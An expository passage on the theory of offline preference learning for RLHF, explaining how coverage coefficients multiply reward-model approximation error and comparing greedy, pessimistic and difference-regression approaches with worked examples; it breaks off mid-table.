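# How coverage coefficients multiply reward approximation error in offline preference learning

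## Reward learning from a fixed set of comparisons, and what coverage measures

Offline preference learning uses a fixed set of recorded judgments between pairs of options to choose how a system should act. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers tune language models to human preferences. They first fit a reward model, a function that assigns a number to every answer, to the recorded judgments. They then tune the language model towards answers with a high fitted reward.

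The fitted reward can be wrong because the dataset is small, and a larger dataset fixes that. It can also be wrong because the family of functions from which the developer picks the reward model does not contain the true reward, and part of this error remains however much data the developer collects. Theorems on offline learning bound the harm from the remaining error by its size on the data multiplied by a coefficient, which is larger when the data cover the answers of some policy less well. When the coefficient is large, a reward model that is accurate on its own data can still lead to a poor policy.

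Most existing guarantees assume that the function class contains the true function. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of guarantees that hold with high probability, lists offline learning with an imperfect function class among the open problems.

### The data and the preference model

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, treat a language model as a policy π that, given a prompt x, produces a response y with probability π(y | x). An annotator sees the prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and the dataset is a list of such choices. In offline RLHF, the learner has only this list. The responses in it often come from the model after supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage of training on example answers. In online RLHF, the learner can request more comparisons during training, including comparisons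 of responses from its current policy.

The usual model of the annotator's choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward r(x, y) and that

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The learner fits a reward function by maximum likelihood, choosing the candidate under which the recorded choices are most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The book also treats the model as a local approximation to a more complex feedback process, so the formula is an assumption about how people choose. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues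 (2023) relax this assumption somewhat. They allow any increasing function in place of σ and let annotators compare whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions.

The learner then freezes the fitted reward and looks for a policy that scores well on it, usually with a penalty for moving far from a reference model. This stage uses no new human judgments, and the resulting policy may well concentrate on responses that annotators rarely saw.

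### Regret, estimation error and approximation error

The reward class is the set of functions the learner chooses from, such as all linear functions of some listed features or all functions that one neural network can compute. The problem is realizable if the class contains the true reward, and agnostic, or misspecified, if the class need not contain it. Suppose annotators care about correctness, but the class contains only functions of a response's length. Then no function in the class can distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one of the same length, and collecting more comparisons would not change this.

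The value V(π) of a policy is the mean true reward of its responses over the distribution of prompts. The regret of a learned policy π̂ against a comparator policy π_c is V(π_c) − V(π̂). The comparator is often the best possible policy, but Zhan and colleagues allow any policy as the comparator. This is useful in practice because a dataset may cover a decent policy thoroughly but the best one hardly at all.

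Write r̂ for the fitted reward and f for the function in the class closest to r. The error of the fit then has two parts:

r̂ − r = (r̂ − f) + (f − r).

The first bracket is estimation error, which comes from having finitely many data and shrinks as they accumulate. The second is approximation error, and it does not depend on the sample size at all. (When the class is misspecified, the split is cleanest for least squares, which converges to the closest function in mean square. A Bradley–Terry fit converges to the function of highest average likelihood, which can be a different member of the class.)

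Both parts appear side by side in a bound from Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. They consider least squares over a finite class of |F| functions, fitted to n examples from one distribution and evaluated on another. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error on the new distribution is at most a constant times

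C ε² + C log(|F|/δ)/n.

Here ε is the approximation error and C is the largest ratio between the new density and the old one. C multiplies both terms. In the second term, this has the same effect as reducing the sample size from n to n/C, so a developer can compensate by collecting C times as much data. The first term doesn't depend on n, so more data doesn't reduce it.

### Two ways to measure approximation error

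The size of ε depends on how we measure the distance between f and r. The sup-norm error is the largest value of |f − r| over all prompts and responses. The data-averaged error is the root mean square of f − r over μ, the distribution of prompts and responses that produced the dataset. The data-averaged error never exceeds the sup-norm error and can be far smaller.

Recent papers use both conventions. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), which studies one-step decision problems called contextual bandits, assumes that some function in the class is within a fixed distance of the true reward at every context and action. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, instead measure approximation error as the smallest mean squared error that any function in the class achieves on the data distribution.

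The choice of norm matters little if the learner is judged on the distribution that produced the data, but it matters a great deal once a policy changes that distribution. A function within 0.05 of the truth everywhere remains within 0.05 under every policy. A function with a root mean square error of 0.05 on the data may have a larger error under some policies, because its errors may all fall on a few rare responses that a policy can produce often. Amortila and colleagues adopt the sup norm because it ensures that the class contains at least one predictor that stays accurate when the distribution changes.

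The stronger assumption is harder to check. A developer can use held-out data to estimate a fitted model's average error on the data distribution, but can't determine its largest error over all responses from any sample from μ. Even if a uniformly good function exists, the fit may not find it, because minimizing average loss on the data can favor a function that is slightly more accurate on common responses but badly wrong on a rare one.

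### Coverage coefficients

Concentrability coefficients measure how much more often a policy gives certain responses than they appear in the data. Let d_π be the distribution of prompt–response pairs under policy π, and let w = d_π/μ be its ratio to the data distribution μ. In multi-step problems, the same definition applies to state–action pairs, and d_π is how often the policy visits each pair.

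Two summaries of w are common. Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use the largest ratio, that is, the smallest constant that w never exceeds. The milder summary is the mean-square ratio

C(π) = E_μ[w²] = E_π[w],

where E_μ and E_π are averages over the data and over the policy's own responses. The second form shows that a high ratio counts only in proportion to how often the policy goes there. Since an average cannot exceed a maximum, C(π) is never larger than the largest ratio. Both equal 1 when the policy reproduces the data distribution. Both are infinite when, on a finite set of responses, the policy gives one that the data distribution never produces.

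The largest ratio can be much larger than the mean-square ratio. *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao, 2023), which states the milder coefficient as the square root of C(π), gives an example with two actions. The data contain the second action with probability η², and the policy takes it with probability η. With η = 0.01, the action makes up one in ten thousand data points and one in a hundred of the policy's choices. The largest ratio is then 100, while the mean-square ratio is about 1.98 and stays below 2 however small η becomes.

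The more important distinction is which policies the data must cover. A single-policy coefficient is finite whenever the data cover the comparator policy. An all-policy (or uniform) coefficient takes the worst case over every policy the learner might output. For one prompt with K possible responses, the rarest response makes up at most 1/K of the data, so a policy that always gives it has a coefficient of at least K. The all-policy coefficient is therefore at least K, and uniform sampling achieves that minimum. For answers several hundred words long, K is astronomically large. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) makes the same point with Go, where almost every position is reachable under some policy.

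Lee and colleagues define an intermediate coefficient by restricting the all-policy coefficient to responses that at least one function in the reward class ranks first. A learner that maximizes the fitted reward will never choose a response that no function in the class ranks first, so leaving such responses out of the data does no harm. Other coefficients make further use of the class's structure. For linear models, feature coverage compares directions in feature space instead of individual responses. Some multi-step coefficients compare Bellman errors, which measure how inconsistent a value function is from one step to the next.

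### The change-of-distribution inequality

One short calculation connects the error on the data to the error under a policy. Let g = r̂ − r be the error of the fitted reward at each prompt and response. Suppose that the data distribution gives positive probability to everything the policy does. Reweighting by the density ratio turns an average over the policy into an average over the data:

E_π[g] = E_μ[w g].

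The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the product of the root mean squares. Hence

|E_π[g]| ≤ √E_μ[w²] · √E_μ[g²] = √C(π) × (root mean square error on the data).

The left side is the error in the value that the fitted reward assigns to π. Root mean square errors obey the triangle inequality, so the last factor is at most the estimation error plus the approximation error. As the data grow without limit, the estimation error vanishes, leaving √C(π) times the data-averaged approximation error. Theorists call this effect misspecification amplification when the multiplier, here √C(π), exceeds a constant.

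The exponent on the coverage coefficient depends on which error a theorem bounds. The inequality above bounds the mean error under π, and the mean-square ratio is enough for that. A bound on the mean squared error under π needs the largest ratio, which appears without a root: E_π[g²] ≤ (largest ratio) × E_μ[g²]. The regression bound of Amortila and colleagues has this form. Taking square roots of both sides again gives a multiplier of the form √C.

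The inequality can be exact, as in this example with one prompt. One response makes up 1% of the data, and the fitted reward is 0.5 too high for that response and correct for all others. The mean squared error on the data is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so the data-averaged error is its square root, 0.05. A policy that always gives the rare response has C(π) = 1/0.01 = 100. The bound is √100 × 0.05 = 0.5, which equals the reward error for that response.

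The same fitted reward gives different results for other policies. In the table, a policy that does not give the rare response spreads its probability over the other responses in proportion to their frequency in the data.

| How often the policy gives the rare response | Largest ratio | C(π) | Bound on mean error | Actual mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 1%, as in the data | 1 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
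| Half the time | 50 | 25.3 | 0.251 | 0.25 |
| Always | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bound is loose for policies close to the data and tight for policies that concentrate on the error. Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality when w and g are proportional, which means the policy puts its extra weight exactly where the fitted reward is wrong. This is much more likely for a policy chosen to maximize the fitted reward than for one chosen for unrelated reasons, because maximizing the fitted reward favors responses whose reward is overestimated. Suppose the rare response is truly worse than the best one by 0.4. The fitted reward then places it 0.1 ahead, so a policy that maximizes the fitted reward always gives the rare response and loses 0.4 in true reward.

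### Greedy and pessimistic choice

A greedy learner maximizes the fitted reward, while a pessimistic learner maximizes a lower estimate that falls further below the fitted reward where there is less data.

Chen and colleagues show why this matters using a choice between two arms with noisy rewards. Arm 1 has mean reward 1 and arm 2 has mean reward 0, each with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Of N observations, N − 1 come from arm 1 and one comes from arm 2, so the data cover the best arm almost perfectly. Yet the greedy learner's expected loss is at least 0.075 for every N (about 0.16 when N is large), because the single observation of arm 2 is sometimes above 1 by chance, and more observations of arm 1 don't correct it.

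The pessimistic rule subtracts from each arm's average a penalty of √(2 log(4A/δ)/N_a), where A is the number of arms, N_a the number of observations of arm a, and δ the tolerated probability of failure. With two arms and δ = 0.05, the penalty for the arm seen once is about 3.2. The learner would choose that arm over a well-observed arm 1 only if its one observation exceeded roughly 4.2, which happens less than once in ten thousand tries.

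The rule works because, with high probability, every arm's true mean lies within one penalty of its observed average. The best arm's true mean is then at most its lower estimate plus twice its penalty. The chosen arm's lower estimate is at least as high as the best arm's, and its true mean is at least its own lower estimate. The loss is therefore at most twice the best arm's penalty. If the best arm has a share of 1/C in the data, then for N large enough relative to C the loss is at most 4√(C log(4A/δ)/N). The bound requires coverage of the best arm only, which is why pessimism is paired with single-policy coefficients.

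This argument covers estimation error but not approximation error. A penalty computed from counts shrinks wherever data are plentiful, even if the reward class cannot fit them. In the 1% example, a dataset of a million responses contains the rare one about ten thousand times, and the two-arm penalty for that many observations is about 0.03. If the error of 0.5 comes from a limited reward class, subtracting 0.03 does not remove it. To protect against such errors, the penalty must include an allowance for misspecification, whose size the learner must know or guess.

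### Comparisons identify only differences

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Adding any function c(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine c(x). The raw error r̂ − r includes this arbitrary shift, so a bound in terms of it could be large even when r̂ gets the reward differences between responses to the same prompt exactly right.

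Such shifts do not change regret, because the comparator and the learned policy answer the same prompts, so c(x) cancels in the difference between their values. The error measure should also be unaffected by these shifts. Lee and colleagues obtain such a measure by centering: for each prompt, they subtract from a function its average over the data policy's responses. Centering preserves the difference between the function's values at any two responses to the same prompt. It also matches what pairwise data measure, because if both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the data policy, the mean squared error on reward differences is exactly twice the mean squared centered error.

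Centering changes which reward classes count as misspecified. Suppose every response to an easy prompt earns a high reward, and the class can represent how rewards differ between responses to the same prompt but not how easy each prompt is. The uncentered approximation error may be large, but the centered error is zero, so the misspecification doesn't affect a learner that uses only reward differences.

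The change-of-distribution inequality still holds for centered errors, with a slightly smaller multiplier. A centered error averages to zero on the data, so we can replace w by w − 1 in the derivation, and the multiplier becomes √(C(π) − 1). In the 1% example, the centered error is 0.495 at the rare response and −0.005 elsewhere, with a root mean square of about 0.0497. Multiplying by √99 gives 0.495, which is again exactly the error of the policy that always gives the rare response.

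Zhan and colleagues handle the same problem by subtracting the mean reward of a fixed reference distribution of trajectories. Their learner evaluates a policy by how far its mean reward exceeds this baseline, a difference that comparisons can help estimate.

Estimating the reward difference between two responses also requires a chain of comparisons connecting them. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that, for a fixed finite set of items, maximum likelihood identifies Bradley–Terry rewards up to one additive constant only if the graph of comparisons is strongly connected. If annotators compared refusals only with other refusals and full answers only with other full answers, the data would leave the gap between the two groups undetermined, even if each response appeared thousands of times. A density ratio for single responses would not show this problem, so coverage has to refer to pairs when the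 pairing is selective.

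## One fitted reward, two ways to choose a policy

In the simplest case, a one-step problem, the learner fits one reward function and uses it to pick a response to each prompt. Lee and colleagues bound the regret of a greedy learner and a pessimistic learner that start from the same fitted reward. Both bounds multiply the same reward error on the data by a coverage coefficient. The greedy learner's coefficient depends on every policy it might output, while the pessimistic learner's depends only on the optimal policy.

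### The dataset and the two coefficients

The dataset contains N_x independently sampled prompts, with N_a responses to each drawn from a data policy π_data, for a total of N = N_x N_a responses. Each response has a numerical rating, which equals its true reward plus noise and never exceeds R_max in absolute value. The ratings might come from people, an automatic checker or another model.

The learner can fit these ratings one by one (pointwise regression) or fit the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt (difference regression). Difference regression resembles a Bradley–Terry fit, with squared error in place of the logistic loss. The paper's theory does not extend to the logistic loss, but the two regret bounds require only a bound on the error of the fitted reward, so they also apply to a reward model fitted to comparisons.

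Let Δ(x, y) be the error of the fitted reward r̂, centered so that it averages to zero over the data policy's responses to each prompt. Suppose its root mean square over the data is at most γ, which includes both estimation and approximation error.

For a deterministic policy, which gives a single response π(x) to each prompt, the mean-square density ratio simplifies to

C(π) = E_x[1/π_data(π(x) | x)].

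Write C* for the coefficient of the optimal policy π*. The restricted all-policy coefficient is

C_all = E_x[max 1/π_data(y | x)],

where the maximum runs over the responses y that at least one function in the reward class ranks first for prompt x. The two regret bounds are then

- greedy regret ≤ 2√(C_all − 1) · γ
- pessimistic regret ≤ 2√(C* − 1) · γ.

Suppose that, for every prompt, the data policy gives the best response 90% of the time and the rarest response that any function in the class ranks first 0.1% of the time. Then C* is about 1.11 and C_all is 1,000. With γ = 0.02, the greedy bound is about 1.26 and the pessimistic bound is about 0.013.

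The −1 under each root comes from centering, and it makes the pessimistic bound zero when the data policy always gives the optimal response. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* contains a similar term for estimation error. With S distinct prompts, its pessimistic rule has regret of order √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N, ignoring logarithms, where C* is the largest density ratio. The rule can be applied without knowing C*.

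### Where greedy choice needs all-policy coverage

Both proofs use the change-of-distribution inequality for centered errors: for any policy π, the average of Δ(x, π(x)) over prompts is at most γ√(C(π) − 1) in absolute value. Let π̂ be the greedy policy. Its loss on one prompt is

r(x, π*(x)) − r(x, π̂(x)) = [r̂(x, π*(x)) − r̂(x, π̂(x))] + Δ(x, π̂(x)) − Δ(x, π*(x)).

The bracket is never positive, because π̂ picks the response with the highest fitted reward. This leaves the error at the chosen response and the error at the optimal response. Averaging over prompts and applying the inequality to each gives

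greedy regret ≤ γ√(C(π̂) − 1) + γ√(C* − 1).

The optimal policy does not depend on the dataset, so its coefficient is a fixed number. The output policy π̂ is unknown before fitting because it depends on the dataset, so a guarantee made in advance must replace C(π̂) with its worst case, C_all. This is why greedy choice requires all-policy coverage. After fitting, a learner that knows π_data can compute C(π̂), which may be far below C_all.

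Lee and colleagues reach their bound slightly differently. They replace both errors at once by twice the largest |Δ(x, y)| among the possible winners for that prompt, which is where the factor 2√(C_all − 1) comes from. For this they need the optimal response to be a possible winner, and here they use an assumption called weak realizability. It states that

r(x, y) = f*(x, y) + b*(x),

where f* belongs to the reward class and b* is any function of the prompt. In other words, the class contains the true reward up to a separate shift for each prompt. Since the shift doesn't change which response is best, f* ranks the optimal response first.

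Without weak realizability, the class may contain no function that ranks the optimal response first. The greedy policy still picks a response that some function in the class ranks first, so the two-term bound holds with C_all in place of C(π̂), and the greedy policy's regret is at most γ(√(C_all − 1) + √(C* − 1)).

### What pessimism needs instead

The pessimistic learner chooses the policy that maximizes

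E_x[r̂(x, π(x))] − γ√(C(π) − 1).

The penalty equals the largest amount by which the fitted reward could overrate the policy on average. The proof has three steps, with all values centered:

1. The true value of π̂ is at least its fitted value minus its penalty.
2. Since π̂ maximizes the penalized value, its fitted value minus its penalty is at least the fitted value of π* minus the penalty of π*.
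3. The fitted value of π* is at least its true value minus the penalty of π*.

Together, these steps show that the regret is at most twice the penalty of π*, or 2γ√(C* − 1). The coefficient C(π̂) does not appear in this bound because the learner subtracted as much from the value of π̂ as the error could have added. The steps don't use weak realizability. They also don't use the optimality of π*, so the same bound holds against any policy the learner searches over.

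The argument also works with other error bounds. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) applies it to measures of risk that depend on the whole distribution of rewards. If an error bound holds for all policies at once, the learner's loss depends only on the bound for the optimal policy.

The learner must know π_data to compute the penalty. A developer who sampled the responses from a language model can compute their probabilities if that model is still available, but can't do this for responses that people wrote or that came from unknown models. For long answers, even C* is enormous, because any one exact text has a tiny probability. A comparator that spreads its probability over many good answers can have a much smaller coefficient. The three steps also work for such policies with the general mean-square ratio, although Lee and colleagues define C(π) only for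 deterministic policies.

The learner must also know an upper bound on γ. For pointwise regression, Lee and colleagues prove a bound on γ² that includes 2ε, where ε is the smallest mean squared error that any function in the class achieves on the data distribution. (The data-averaged approximation error is then √ε.) The learner doesn't know ε. Lee and colleagues mention its worst-case value, 2B² + 2R_max², where B is the largest absolute value of any function in the class, but warn that this can be too crude. If B and R_max are both 1, this value is 4 and the learner must set γ to at least √8, or about 2.8. In the example with a 90% response, the penalty for switching to any other response then exceeds 7. Fitted rewards can differ by at most 2, so the learner would always choose the most common response.

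Held-out ratings can give a better bound. On average, half the mean squared error on held-out rating differences equals the mean squared centered error plus the variance of the rating noise. With enough held-out pairs, it is therefore an upper bound on the squared error that γ must cover, and is fairly tight if the ratings have little noise.

Related work studies learning when an adversary has changed a fraction of the dataset. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, find that a learner needs no penalty if the data cover every feature direction. Without such coverage, their algorithm must be given the corrupted fraction to set its penalty, and they prove that no algorithm can adapt to an unknown fraction in general. This impossibility result does not carry over directly to a limited reward class, because a limited class leaves held-out ratings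 intact, while an adversary can corrupt them too.

### When the assumed error is too small

Suppose the learner uses a number g in its penalty instead of γ. The proof by Lee and colleagues then needs just one change. The true error bounds in steps 1 and 3 still contain γ, but the policy now maximizes a value penalized with g. Writing V̂ for the mean centered fitted reward of a policy and V for its mean centered true reward, the steps become

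- V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − γ√(C(π̂) − 1)
- V̂(π̂) − g√(C(π̂) − 1) ≥ V̂(π*) − g√(C* − 1)
- V̂(π*) ≥ V(π*) − γ√(C* − 1).

Adding these inequalities gives

regret ≤ (γ + g)√(C* − 1) + (γ − g)√(C(π̂) − 1).

When g = γ, the output policy's coefficient drops out, leaving the original bound. When g is below γ, the coefficient multiplies the shortfall γ − g. When g = 0, the learner is greedy and the formula reduces to the two-term greedy bound. When g is above γ, the regret is at most (γ + g)√(C* − 1), so overstating the error adds little to the bound if the data cover the optimal policy well.

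In the one-prompt example from the previous section, γ is about 0.0497. The rare response makes up 1% of the data, and its true reward is 0.4 lower than the best response's, but its fitted reward is 0.1 higher. If the best response makes up half the data, the penalty is g for the best response and about 9.95g for the rare one, so the learner avoids the rare response only if g exceeds roughly 0.011.

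| Value g used in the penalty | Response chosen | Actual regret | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | Rare | 0.4 | 0.545 |
| 0.01 | Rare | 0.4 | 0.455 |
| 0.02 | Best | 0 | 0.099 |
| 0.0497 (equal to γ) | Best | 0 | 0.099 |

A penalty that accounts only for estimation error eventually fails in this way, because g falls towards zero as the dataset grows but γ does not. The pessimistic learner's guarantee then approaches the greedy learner's, and the data must again cover whatever policy the learner outputs.

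### Removing error that depends only on the prompt

Pessimism reduces the multiplier and leaves γ as it is. Fitting reward differences can reduce γ itself. For any candidate function f, the mean squared error on the data splits into two parts:

E[(f − r)²] = (mean squared centered error) + E_x[(f̄(x) − r̄(x))²],

where f̄(x) and r̄(x) are averages over the data policy's responses to prompt x. An error in f̄(x) does no direct harm, but pointwise regression minimizes the sum, and it may accept a larger centered error in exchange for a better fit to the prompt averages. Difference regression minimizes only the centered error, because any term b*(x) cancels when the learner subtracts one rating from another for the same prompt.

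Lee and colleagues construct an example in which pointwise regression chooses the wrong response however large the dataset is. The example has R_max = 1 and two equally common prompts, A and B, with the same two responses. Response 1 has a reward 1/8 higher than response 2 for both prompts, and both responses to prompt A have an extra 3/4 added to their reward. The data policy chooses response 2 three quarters of the time for prompt A, and response 1 three quarters of the time for prompt B. Response 2 therefore has the higher average rating in the data, but only because it appears more often with prompt A, where both responses are rated highly.

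The reward class contains two functions, neither of which depends on the prompt. One assigns the correct response-dependent values, 1/8 and 0, and has a mean squared error of about 0.28. The other assigns the average observed ratings, 5/16 and 9/16, and has a mean squared error of about 0.105, so pointwise regression selects it. The greedy policy then gives response 2 to both prompts and has a regret of 1/8. With noiseless ratings, the probability that pointwise regression selects the correct function is at most exp(−25N_x/288), which is below 0.02% for 100 prompts. Difference regression selects the correct function if at least one prompt in the dataset has both responses.

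Pessimism does not correct this mistake. The data policy chooses each response with probability at least 1/4, so coverage is good and C_all is only 4. The misleading function has a centered error of about 0.162. If the learner uses exactly this value in its penalty, it still chooses response 2 for both prompts, because the penalty is too small to offset that response's lead in fitted reward.

For a finite class of |F| functions, Lee and colleagues bound the mean squared centered error of both methods. Let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of the rating noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of pointwise regression is at most

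2ε + [(22B² + 4B·R_max)/N_x + 18σ²/N] · log(|F|/δ).

With at least two responses per prompt and under weak realizability, the error of difference regression is at most

(8/3) · [7B²/N_x + (12σ² + 8B·R_max)/N] · log(2|F|/δ).

The bound for difference regression has no approximation term, so the error goes to zero with enough data. The bound also divides the term B·R_max by the total number of responses instead of the number of prompts. This helps when rewards vary much more between prompts than the functions in the class do. Both bounds still have terms divided by N_x, because extra responses to the same prompts give no information about new prompts.

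The factor 2 in front of ε comes from simplifying the bound. For a fixed finite class, the excess over ε vanishes as the number of prompts grows, so the centered error of pointwise regression is at most ε in the limit. Under weak realizability, its greedy regret is then at most 2√(C_all − 1) · √ε. The centered-error bound for difference regression also requires weak realizability, but the one for pointwise regression does not.

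### Two tests of fitting differences

A disadvantage of difference regression is that it discards the information in absolute ratings. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of this in a simulation with linear reward models, 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt. The part of the true reward that varies with the response has a root mean square of 1 and depends on only one binary feature of the response. For each prompt, the data policy usually produces one value of this feature and produces the other with probability q. A second setting, β, is the root mean square of an added reward term that depends only on the prompt.

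The table shows the greedy regret of pointwise regression minus that of difference regression, averaged over eight simulated problems with 20 datasets each. Positive numbers mean difference regression did better.

| Probability q of the less common value | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 0.02 | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 0.2 | −0.0002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |
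| 0.5 | −0.0001 | +0.0002 | +0.005 |

With no prompt-only term, pointwise regression did better at every q, though only slightly when q was above zero. As the prompt-only term grew, difference regression overtook it. The advantage was small at q = 0.5, where the data policy gives both feature values equally often for every prompt. The prompt-only term is then uncorrelated with the responses in the data, so it does not bias pointwise regression's estimate of the response's effect.

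At q = 0, no prompt has responses with both feature values, so rating differences contain no information about the feature that matters. Pointwise regression can still learn the feature's effect, because the favored value varies between prompts and absolute ratings can be compared across prompts. Lee and colleagues also tried a mixture of the two losses, weighted to minimize error on held-out rating differences. For q above zero, the mixture came close to the better of the two methods without using β or q. At q = 0 it did worse, because the held-out differences also contain no information about the feature.

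In a test with language models, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts from seven public datasets covering chat, mathematics, programming and summarization. They sampled 1,000 responses to each prompt from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They scored the responses with three existing reward models and treated each one's scores as the true reward. Using 800 of the prompts, they fitted linear models to the language model's internal representations of the responses. For each of the other 200 prompts, the fitted model picked one of the 1,000 responses, and its regret was the difference in true reward between that response and the highest-rated one.

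With at least 64 rated responses per training prompt, difference regression had lower mean regret under all three reward models, and the 95% confidence intervals for the paired differences all excluded zero. At 512 responses per prompt, its regret was lower by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

These results support fitting differences when each prompt has many numerical ratings. They don't identify the reason for the gain, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows how much of the approximation error depended only on the prompt. This test also couldn't have compared greedy with pessimistic choice. If the options are the 1,000 stored responses, each equally likely, every deterministic policy has C(π) = 1,000, so the penalty is the same for all of them and doesn't affect which one is chosen.

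A smaller experiment came closer to RLHF by using preferences between reasoning steps. Lee and colleagues trained scoring models to guide a search for solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems. A linear model trained on preferences led to 16 correct answers, and one trained on numerical values led to 15. With small neural networks, the counts were 13 and 10, respectively. These differences are too small to support strong conclusions, especially because each method had only one search run.

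### Error that depends on the response

Differencing does not help when no function in the reward class captures how rewards differ between responses to the same prompt. For example, functions of length alone cannot capture these differences when annotators care about correctness. Without weak realizability, difference regression converges to the smallest centered error the class allows, which is generally above zero, and the coverage coefficient multiplies this error.

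Lee and colleagues prove that some such multiplication is unavoidable in the worst case. For any C of at least 2, any small enough ε and a dataset that is not too small, they construct a family of problems with C_all = C and C* ≤ C. For every learner, some true reward in the family leads to an expected regret of at least

(1/48) · [√(Cε) + R_max√(C log₂|F|/N)].

This lower bound applies to learners that may output any policy and may know the data policy, the reward class and ε. For pessimistic choice after pointwise regression, the approximation term is at most 2√(2(C* − 1)ε). The lower bound depends on coverage and approximation error in the same way.

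In the construction, each prompt has two possible responses, and one of them makes up only 1/C of the data. For prompts with half the total probability, every function in the class assigns the two responses equal rewards, but their true rewards differ by √(2Cε), and which response is better varies from prompt to prompt. The class misrepresents only the rare response's reward, and rare responses to these prompts make up 1/(2C) of the data, so the mean squared approximation error is 2Cε/(2C) = ε. There are so many of these prompts that the learner sees the rare response to any one of them too few times to tell which response is better.

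The number of prompts in the construction grows with the dataset, so the result does not rule out learning each prompt separately when there are few prompts and plenty of data. Language models usually don't meet this condition, since most prompts they receive do not appear in the preference data.

The lower bound concerns data-averaged error. In the same construction, the sup-norm error is √(2Cε), which is as large as the possible loss on a single prompt. A guarantee in terms of sup-norm error could therefore avoid the factor √C without contradicting the lower bound.

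## Linear reward models and coverage of feature directions

Coverage coefficients based on individual responses are enormous for long answers. A linear reward model describes each response by d numerical features, so what the learner infers about one response applies to others with similar features. The data then need to cover only the feature directions that a policy uses. But if the true reward is not exactly linear in the features, small errors on the compared responses can grow when the model extrapolates to other responses.

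### Fitting weights to feature differences

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is θ*·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a known feature vector and θ* is an unknown vector of weights. For a language model, φ usually comes from the pretrained network without its last layer. The feature vectors have length at most L, and θ* has length at most B.

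The Bradley–Terry probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is σ(θ*·z), where z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), so a comparison affects the fit only through the feature difference z. The learner estimates the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood. If the two responses in a pair rarely differ in some feature, the learner can't estimate that feature's weight well. The matrix Σ, the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons, measures how much paired responses differ in each feature direction. For any weights θ, the quantity θᵀΣθ is the mean squared difference between the rewards that θ assigns to the two responses in a pair.

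When Σ is invertible, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ ρ, where ρ is a constant times (1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

Here γ = 1/(2 + eᴹ + e⁻ᴹ) is the smallest slope of σ over the allowed reward differences, which are at most M = 2LB. The true weights therefore lie in an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is narrow in directions where the features of compared responses differ a lot and wide in the others. If the features never differ in some direction, the learner adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ. In that direction, the bound on the reward error is no better than the one implied by the weights' maximum length.

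### The feature coverage coefficient

Let v = E_π[φ] − φ₀ be the feature difference of a policy π, where φ₀ is a fixed reference vector. The feature coverage coefficient of π is

‖v‖ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

From here on, ‖·‖ means this norm. A larger value means worse coverage. Equivalently, the coefficient is the largest value of |θ·v| divided by the root mean square of θ·z in the data, over all weights θ. It therefore measures the reward gap a policy could create relative to the typical gap between compared responses. This ratio can also be defined for nonlinear reward classes.

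The reference vector does not affect which policy is best, but it can determine whether the coefficient is finite. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides no information about the first feature's weight, so the coefficient of the first response is infinite when φ₀ = 0. It is 1 when φ₀ = (1, 0). They recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. Another choice is the mean feature vector of a baseline policy that answers the same prompts. Features that depend only on the prompt then cancel, and θ*·v is the value of π minus the value of the baseline.

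For any parameter in the ellipsoid, a policy's value relative to the reference differs from its fitted value θ̂·v by at most ρ‖v‖. The pessimistic learner therefore maximizes θ̂·v − ρ‖v‖. By the three-step argument from the previous section, its regret against a comparator policy with feature difference v_c is at most 2ρ‖v_c‖. This bound requires the data to cover only the comparator policy, a condition called single-policy coverage. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for large enough n, every learner has regret of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose optimal policy has a coverage coefficient of at most Λ.

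Greedy choice has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues show this with one prompt and four responses. (Their third feature is zero for all four, so the table omits it.)

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

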